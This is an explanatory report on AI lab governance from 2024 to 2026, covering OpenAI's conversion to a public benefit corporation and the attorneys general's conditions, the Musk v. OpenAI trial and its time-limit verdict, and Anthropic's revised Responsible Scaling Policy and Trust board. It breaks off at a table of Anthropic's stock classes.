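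On December 27, OpenAI (2024) published its plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have been very rich but would no longer have governed AGI or anything else the company built.

OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in that much wanted "conventional equity". It also complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". In 2019 OpenAI had treated this restriction as a safeguard, warning investors that the directors' duties ran only to the nonprofit.

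According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags". He feared that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the business would leave the business too free to become a "normal company".

### The attorneys general's conditions

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after OpenAI's plans to convert became public. In Delaware the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the deal. She worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

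On May 5, 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. In the same announcement, Altman told employees that OpenAI would replace the capped-profit structure with one "where everyone has stock". Investors therefore still got the uncapped shares they wanted.

Negotiations over the details took almost six more months. OpenAI signed an agreement with Bonta's office dated October 27, and Jennings announced on October 28 that she would not object. OpenAI completed the conversion that day. The main conditions were these:

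- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.
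- The company must publish the Charter and report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.

In its agreement with the California Department of Justice, OpenAI made its promises for the first time in a contract with a public official, who can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, whereas OpenAI's directors could rewrite the Charter or the bylaws whenever they liked.

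But the agreement lets the nonprofit give up its control of the company. That control depends on a special class of shares, Class N, which the nonprofit's directors alone can decide to surrender. They must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of the nonprofit's right to appoint the company's directors. They do not need the state's permission, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court quickly.

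The company's stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that investors could use this power against directors they thought cared too much about the mission. The threat is small for now because the nonprofit owns 26% of the shares. If each share carries one vote, removing a director the nonprofit supported would take about 90% of the remaining votes, or 74% if its stake fell to 10%. The nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

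### The safety committee

Altman was an original member of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which at first could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). He left in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and the committee gained authority over releases.

The attorneys general preserved that authority and made it harder to remove. The committee can require changes to a model or stop its release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company had to sign a contract giving the committee a right of approval over safety decisions. Kolter may attend all the company's board meetings and see what its directors see, but he has no vote there.

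The extent of these powers is unclear because OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that defines them. The published terms mention halting a model's release, but not stopping OpenAI from using a dangerous model internally. The committee's part-time members also depend on a company with thousands of employees for information, a weakness that hampered the board in 2023. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts.

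In September 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and is a former trustee of Anthropic's Trust. The board had considered him for a seat in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both the company's and the nonprofit's boards, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer at the company.

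His appointment met the attorneys general's one-year deadline about seven weeks early. The foundation met it by adding a newcomer instead of moving an existing director off the company's board, as OpenAI's *Our structure* had suggested it would.

### What replaced the profit cap

After the conversion, the foundation held 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, nearly ten times the $13.8 billion it had invested. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All these shareholders now own ordinary stock with no limit on its returns.

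Suppose two people each invested $10 million in OpenAI, one under the 2019 cap on returns of 100 times the investment and the other with no cap, and each stake would eventually pay $5 billion before any cap was applied.

| | Capped investor | Uncapped investor |
|---|---|---|
| Investor receives | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Nonprofit receives from this stake | $4 billion | $0 |

The nonprofit got a larger share of the company in return. Press reports in 2023 put its stake in the old business at about 2%, plus everything above the caps. Let C be the most that all the capped investors together could ever receive, and T the total that the business eventually pays out. Once every investor had reached the cap, the nonprofit would have received T − C. It now receives 0.26T, if its stake stays at 26%. The old terms would have been better for it only if

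T − C > 0.26T, or T > 1.35C.

OpenAI has not published the caps, so nobody outside the company can calculate C. If C were $1 trillion and OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get about $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The new terms are therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but worse if AGI turns out to be as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected.

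A warrant, which is a right to receive shares later, makes up for some of that loss. The foundation will get additional stock if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI calls the extra stock "significant" but has not disclosed the formula. Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant could give the foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

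Altman said OpenAI was ending the cap because it had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AI companies. Competition does make enormous profits less likely, but if no investor was ever going to reach the cap, keeping it would have cost them nothing. Investors made billions of dollars in funding conditional on its removal, so some of them probably thought it might apply to them, especially as OpenAI had planned lower caps for later rounds. Others may have just wanted shares that were easy to value and sell.

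### The word "safely"

Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the mission statements in OpenAI's annual tax returns for 2016 to 2024. In the 2016 return, OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". By 2021 it planned to develop and deploy safe AI itself. The 2022 return added "safely", so the mission became building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2024 return, which OpenAI released in November 2025, replaced the whole statement with one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

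The word "safely" was in only two of the earlier filings, not all of them as Gioino writes, although all of them mentioned safe AI in some way. The new sentence closely follows the mission in the 2018 Charter, which is older than the sentence that was replaced.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the deletion, wrote that without an explicit reference to safety in either mission, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The conditions of October 2025 address much of this objection, because under the company's certificate of incorporation, directors must now consider only the mission when they decide on safety. That requirement is a stronger safeguard than a word in a tax return that OpenAI could edit each year.

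The same edit removed another phrase, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which OpenAI had used since its launch in 2015. No condition from the attorneys general replaced it. On matters other than safety and security, the company's directors must now weigh stockholders' financial interests.

### The promise to assist a rival

On April 26, 2026, Altman published new principles for OpenAI. They omit the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI and start helping it, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026). OpenAI instead expects that it will sometimes work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This promise is broader because it does not depend on a rival being ahead, but vaguer because it lacks a numerical trigger like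 the Charter's. Altman also argues in the new principles against letting a few companies control superintelligence. heise online suggests this could be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation.

OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter. A day after the principles appeared, Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019. OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to publish the Charter. Delaware went further and required the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this requirement "one of the key concessions that we got".

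The promise to help a rival is therefore still in force, and two states have an interest in it. But it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI still decides whether a rival qualifies. OpenAI has not said that any competitor meets the Charter's conditions. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, and its revenue had overtaken OpenAI's by August 2026, but revenue is a poor measure of how close a lab is to AGI. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain how the promise would work in practice.

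### Microsoft's AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover any AGI that OpenAI built, and the nonprofit could decide what to do with it. In written testimony to the US Senate in 2023, Altman said AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

The clause needed a definition of AGI that two companies could apply, and the Charter's would have been hard to test in court. An unpublished 2023 agreement, which The Information reported in December 2024, counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The nonprofit would therefore have gained exclusive control of the technology only once the technology could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

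In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. But Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 and include AGI. Only some lesser rights still depended on the panel. One was Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first (Fortune, 2025). By then the AGI clause no longer served its original purpose of keeping AGI under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

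The rest of the AGI clause appears to have ended on April 27, 2026, when Microsoft and OpenAI revised their terms. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI shares revenue with it through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded from that phrase that the clause was gone. This is an inference, since neither company said so explicitly, but the phrase is hard to read any other way.

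Google's agreement with DeepMind reportedly has a similar trigger, under which a board takes control of any AGI DeepMind builds. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their trigger at least twice in three years and then apparently removed it, without having to decide whether OpenAI had built AGI. Outsiders had no right to object to any of these changes.

### Whether the nonprofit still controls OpenAI

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit "remains in control" and now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He is right about the resources, because under the old terms the nonprofit might have waited decades for investors to reach their caps and might never have received much.

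Taylor and Altman also argue that OpenAI needs the capital for its mission. Altman said that serving everyone who wants OpenAI's products would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and possibly trillions. The investors' conditions are good evidence that OpenAI could not have raised that much under the cap. But they do not prove that a charity founded to make AGI safe has to raise it, because most of the money will go towards building AGI faster and selling it to more people.

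Critics doubt that the foundation controls the company. Seven of the foundation's nine directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. If the foundation considered dismissing the company's directors, most of the people voting would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. The attorneys general required annual training for directors who serve on both boards, which may remind them of their separate duties but cannot make them independent of each other. The company's board also decides which of its own members count as independent. Experts told CalMatters that there were many ways for the company to end up in charge.

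The nonprofit's legal position is also weaker than before. Until 2025 it managed the business directly and could put the mission first in every decision. Now it can put the mission first only on safety and security, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where profit and the public interest could also conflict. Its overall judgment that the outcome is much better than the December 2024 plan but worse than the structure it replaced seems fair.

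Ian Murray and Alexandra Andhov, in an article republished by the University of Western Australia, call OpenAI a "profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". That understates the foundation's rights, because it can appoint the whole board, which an ordinary shareholder with 26% cannot do. But the conversion did nothing about the pressures that defeated the directors in 2023. Employees can still leave together for a competitor, and the returns on their stock are no longer capped, so they have more to lose if the board puts safety first.

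### The foundation's money and the stock market

The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that about $140.2 billion of this was stock and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it owned.

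The OpenAI Foundation's giving grew quickly in 2026. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). The grants include more than $125 million for public health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 community groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

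When OpenAI converted, the foundation also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but it set no deadline. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience programme. In June the programme was preparing more than $130 million in grants for work that includes model safety, so he may have to decide whether to fund research that exposes dangers in his old company's products. The foundation still had no executive director that month, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

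To spend $25 billion, the foundation will probably have to sell shares, which would be much easier if OpenAI were publicly traded. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. By December OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest in a larger round than it had hoped (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

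A listing would make it much easier for small stockholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. The directors' duty to consider only the mission should protect them if they stop a release for safety reasons, but not if they give up profits for some other public purpose. Selling shares would also leave the foundation with fewer votes to oppose a director's removal, though it would keep its Class N shares and the right to appoint the board.

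### What became of each promise

Nonprofit control is the hardest promise to label, but "changed" is more accurate than "kept", the label OpenAI uses. The foundation can still replace the whole board, but in 2019 the nonprofit also managed the business itself and owed investors nothing.

| Promise | Outcome by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of the business | Changed | The foundation appoints the directors but no longer manages the business |
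| Mission ahead of investors' returns | Changed | The rule now covers only safety and security |
| Cap on investors' profits | Dropped | All investors have held ordinary stock since October 2025 |
| No need to generate a financial return | Dropped | Directors must now weigh stockholders' interests, and the phrase is gone from the tax return |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | Dropped | Microsoft's licence has covered AGI since October 2025 |
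| Help for a safer rival close to AGI | Untested | The Charter remains in force, and OpenAI has not named a rival that qualifies |
| Two directors who serve only the nonprofit (2025) | Kept | Christiano joined Kolter in September 2026 |
| $25 billion for health and AI resilience (2025) | Untested | The foundation has begun to make grants but set no deadline |

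## Musk v. OpenAI and who can enforce a founding promise, 2024 to 2026

While OpenAI was planning its conversion and negotiating with two attorneys general, Elon Musk was trying to enforce its founding promises in court. He sued in California state court in February 2024 and started again in federal court that August. By November, he and his co-plaintiffs had 26 claims against defendants including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Reid Hoffman and Microsoft. The central claim depended on whether emails and conversations among founders can create a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated assets for the purpose for which they were given.

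Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers raised the main weakness in Musk's case in February 2025, when she asked why he had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that Musk and Altman had been very close and that the relationship was "built on trust". The judge replied that it was "just a lot of money" to hand over "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025).

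### Contract, conditional gift or trust

A donor can attach terms to a donation through an ordinary contract, a conditional gift or a charitable trust. In a conditional gift, the document expressly requires the charity to forfeit the money if it breaks the condition. A charitable trust requires an intention to create a trust, some property and a charitable purpose. California's courts prefer to treat a gift as a trust unless the donor clearly made it conditional.

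Musk had no contract or gift document, so he relied on emails, including his "Agree on all" of June 2015. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive" but thought his chance of proving a trust was a "toss-up", so she refused to block OpenAI's conversion. She offered an early trial instead, because an unlawful conversion could harm the public. In October 2025 Musk dropped his claim that the founders had an implied contract and chose to argue unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept a benefit they should in fairness return.

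A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that money given to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, but money given to the hospital generally does not, according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were general support. Musk testified that he had given on the terms that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in January 2026 that such terms could create a trust even though they matched what OpenAI already was, and she left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached them.

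That was hard to prove, because a donor who likes a charity as it is may write much the same emails as one who insists that it never change. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers pointed to his 2015 warning about funding something that went in the wrong direction, which he sent after Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. The warning shows that he cared about the terms, but he asked to discuss governance and did not state a condition.

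### Who may sue

Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court also allowed suits by people with a "special interest" in a trust, such as its trustees, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public.

Judges have since had to decide whether donors belong to that group. Many rely on the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law by legal scholars. The 1959 edition excluded people who had merely created a trust, but the 2012 edition includes them. In 2005, a California court let a donor sue after the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) failed to hire a qualified person for a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had funded.

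OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing, meaning no right to bring the claim. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in her January order, which FindLaw reproduces. She also rejected the argument that he had lost standing by giving through donor-advised funds and YC.org, since they had passed the money on as he recommended. She reasoned that many charitable trusts would become much harder to enforce if donors lost standing this way. Her ruling could help other wealthy donors, who often use such funds, but other courts do not have to follow one federal trial judge's reading of California law.

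Musk and his co-plaintiff, Shivon Zilis, lost a different claim because they had resigned from OpenAI, Musk in 2018 and Zilis in 2023. California lets a charity's current directors, officers and members sue over deals in which a director has a material financial interest, so among directors, only Altman and his colleagues could still sue.

Musk and Zilis could have brought this claim with the permission of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, but he had not answered their request by March 2025. Musk had listed Bonta as a defendant because Bonta had not responded to efforts to add him as a plaintiff. Bonta declined to join the suit in April, and that October he and Delaware's attorney general negotiated their own conditions with OpenAI.

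Attorneys general have some advantages over donors. They do not have to show that they gave money on particular terms, and nobody can accuse them of running a competitor. But they have many other charities to supervise, and a donor cannot make them act.

### The arguments on each side

Three claims reached the jury. Musk's fraud claims had survived the January ruling but were not among them, and the judge had left his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for later.

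| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit | Three years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI's company | Two years | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | Three years | November 14, 2021 |

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, undo the for-profit structure, and make the defendants pay their gains to OpenAI's charity. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the sum he sought as $150 billion, while *The jury leaves us hanging* (Local News Matters) gives it as $134 billion. The lower figure is about 3,500 times the $38 million he had donated.

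Musk's best evidence came from OpenAI's files. In November 2017 Brockman wrote privately that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". After OpenAI created its capped-profit business in 2019, it moved all of the charity's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. The jury also heard about Brockman's $30 billion stake in OpenAI and Altman's stakes, worth more than $1.65 billion, in companies such as Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras, which had made large deals with OpenAI.

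Brockman's notes show that he felt he owed Musk something. They are weaker evidence of a trust, because Brockman wrote them after Musk had made most of his donations, and they don't mention any terms attached to those donations.

Altman and OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not control it, OPB reports. They had good evidence that he wanted control, since he had sought a majority stake in a for-profit OpenAI in 2017. In February 2025 he also led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The judge thought this offer undermined his claim that a transfer to a for-profit company would cause irreparable harm.

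Musk's conduct makes it hard to believe that he thought the nonprofit form could never change. But a founder who proposes changing the terms with everyone's consent has not agreed that the others may change them without him. OpenAI also told the jury that its foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion, which is a good answer to the charge that the charity ended up with nothing. It does not settle whether OpenAI was supposed to be open source or whether its leaders should have profited.

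To win against Microsoft, Musk had to prove that the company actually knew of a breach. In March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, read about Altman's commercial plans and wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott evidently suspected that donors would object, though he may not have known of any legal duty to them. Microsoft said it had investigated before investing and found no special conditions on Musk's gifts. OpenAI had also assured Microsoft in each agreement that the deal would not breach its obligations to anyone else.

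### When Musk should have known

The time limit ran from when Musk discovered, or should have discovered, that he had a claim. The defendants could point to several early dates. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Altman sent him the terms of the capped-profit business in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

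Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually. He had not seen Microsoft's first two investments as a problem, but his lawyer, Steven Molo, called the third, in January 2023, a "horse of a different color". The terms described in the court's January order partly support Musk.

| Year | Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
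| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from January 2025 |

After n annual increases, the limit on the 2023 investment would have been

$60 billion × 1.2ⁿ.

The limit on this deal would have doubled about every four years and reached roughly $372 billion after ten increases. The earlier investments had fixed limits, so Musk had some reason to treat this one differently.

The public announcements also left out important facts. OpenAI's representative testified that investors' returns had to pass a cap "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit received any of the excess. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the specifics of the cap or told him that nearly all the charity's assets had moved.

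That transfer was one of the strongest facts in Musk's favour, but it took place before all three cut-off dates. The more his lawyers relied on it, the more they invited the jury to ask why he had not sued sooner. They therefore had to present the 2023 deal as the real breach, although the charity's technology had by then belonged to the business for years. The defendants' position was also awkward, because they denied any wrongdoing while arguing that Musk should have noticed it long ago.

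### The trial and verdict

The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Over 11 days of testimony, jurors heard from more than 20 witnesses, including Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

The jurors heard little about the dangers of AI. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the case was not about whether AI harms humanity, and she would not let the AI safety researcher Stuart Russell use the word "extinction" in front of the jury. She had good reason to keep a dispute about donations from turning into a debate on AI risk. But as a result, the trial did not test whether OpenAI had developed AI safely, even though Musk said he had donated partly for that purpose.

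The nine-person jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its verdict. The verdict form had eight questions, and the first, about the time limits for suing, could end the jury's work early, as MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted beforehand. On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI too late.

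Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding immediately. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public (2026). She dismissed all three claims orally and told the parties that a brief written ruling would follow.

Accounts differ on whether the jury decided the claim against Microsoft. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that the jury found this claim late as well. But Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* explains that, under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the remaining questions after their first two answers. Law360 also reports that they did not reach the question about Microsoft. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the breach of trust claim.

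The jury therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether anyone had profited unfairly. It also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival AI business.

The jurors rejected Musk's account of when he should have known he had a claim, but they did not decide whether the claim had merit. Both sides claimed more than that verdict supports. William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts". Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity.

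### The planned appeal

Musk said that day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A losing party normally can't appeal until the trial court has resolved the whole case, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open. Molo said he expected to ask for permission to appeal before they were resolved.

Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn a trial court's findings of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial, since no court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to him.

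### Former partners as enforcers

Ian Murray and Alexandra Andhov, in the article republished by the University of Western Australia, conclude that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. Enforcement is even harder when the promise is informal, because the court needs testimony from the people who made it. By 2026, OpenAI's four leading founders all had a strong interest in how the court interpreted what they had said to one another in 2015, because each was a manager, shareholder or competitor of the company.

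Musk founded xAI 17 months before he filed the federal suit, and the defence could easily attribute the suit to his rivalry with OpenAI. That rivalry doesn't show that his account of the promise was false. Five expert witnesses charged between $1,375 and $5,000 an hour, and few donors without a business interest would have paid for such a case.

Friendship can also delay a lawsuit until it is too late. Altman and Brockman reassured Musk about the nonprofit in 2017, and he kept paying its rent until 2020. A donor in that position has good reason to wait, because suing early means accusing friends of a breach that may not have happened yet. If the charity then changes in small steps, the donor may not recognise a breach until the deadline to sue over the most important step has passed.

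The gift to UCLA was much easier to enforce. The donor had specified what the money was for, and anyone could check whether the university had filled the post. Under the terms, the money would go to another medical school if UCLA failed. Musk could have asked for a similar document in 2016, such as one requiring OpenAI to notify its donors before it moved technology out of the charity. That would have made the promise and the date of any breach easier to prove.

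California's attorney general has been able to enforce OpenAI's founding promise since October 2025, because under his agreement with the company he does not have to prove what the founders meant in their emails.

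## Anthropic's commitments from 2023 to its stock market listing in 2026

Anthropic made its best-known safety promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published on September 19, 2023, four months after it wrote the Trust into its certificate of incorporation. The promise never had an enforcer like California's attorney general. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework" for reducing catastrophic risks from its AI.

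### The promise to pause

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. For example, if tests showed that a new model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to stop until it had stronger protection against theft and misuse. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, adds that the pause covered deployment as well as development.

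Anthropic's board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy but did not need its approval. The trustees could influence the vote only through the directors they elected, and in September 2023 they had not elected any.

Anthropic amended the policy often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Many of these revisions may have been harmless, but a policy that Anthropic can rewrite on its own every few weeks depends on the company's good intentions.

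### The February 2026 revision

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, without the commitment to pause.

| Subject | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities outrun safeguards | Anthropic pauses training and deployment | Anthropic chooses among more flexible responses |
| Plans for safeguards | Requirements fixed in advance for each AI Safety Level | A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" |
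| Reporting | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy | Published risk reports, with rules for outside review |
| Other companies | Anthropic acts alone if necessary | Recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors |

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety policy was competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company should avoid binding itself in advance. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic also said that two years of experience had revealed the policy's shortcomings and that the new version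 would make its decisions more transparent.

The argument about competitors has some force. If only Anthropic stopped, its competitors would build the entire next generation of models, and Anthropic would lose revenue that pays for its safety research. A strict trigger also gives a company a reason to interpret ambiguous test results in its own favour. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and OpenAI was ahead of it, so its leaders could have foreseen this problem when they made the promise. The main difference by 2026 was that a pause would have cost the company far more, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it even when pausing is expensive.

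Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic did not break the policy's rule on amendments, which allowed the board to change the policy. But employees, customers and regulators had reason to treat the commitment to pause as more than a description of current plans, and they had no way to object when Anthropic removed it.

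Laws now do some of what the policy did. GovAI notes that rules in California, New York and the European Union were partly based on safety frameworks like Anthropic's. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company writes its own, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from removing the pause.

### The Trust's majority

The Trust gained the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors in November 2024 but did not use that right until 17 months later. The table shows how many directors the Trust and other stockholders had each elected.

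| Date | Change on the board | Trust's directors | Other directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins and Luke Muehlhauser leaves | 1 | 3 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 | 3 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins | 3 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 | 3 |

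The Trust's directors therefore had a majority for less than seven weeks before Kreps left. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's certificate of incorporation, reports that his seat was still empty on October 7. Under that certificate, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. For more than four months, Dario Amodei would therefore normally have decided any vote that split the Trust's directors from the other three. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

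When Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its scaling policy in late February, the Trust had elected only half the board. The directors it had elected could not have outvoted the others even if they had all wanted to keep the promise, and there is no public evidence that they did.

The Trust is not publicly known to have opposed management over that revision or anything else. This is only weak evidence that the trustees always agreed with the company, because they don't have to publish reports and may have changed some decisions by arguing in private. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Trust works quietly or does very little. One critic, whose post is summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that fundraising and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. The Trust's record doesn't confirm or refute this.

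The trustees have changed even faster than the directors. By late October 2026, four of the five positions were filled, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined in January, was no longer a trustee. Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine remained. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, had joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to Anthropic's filing, the trustees are meant to have expertise in fields including AI safety, but none of these four is known mainly for AI safety work. Two of the four had been trustees for less than six months when the company went public.

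### The five classes of stock

Anthropic filed for its listing on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's structure as "novel". The structure divides money and votes among five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
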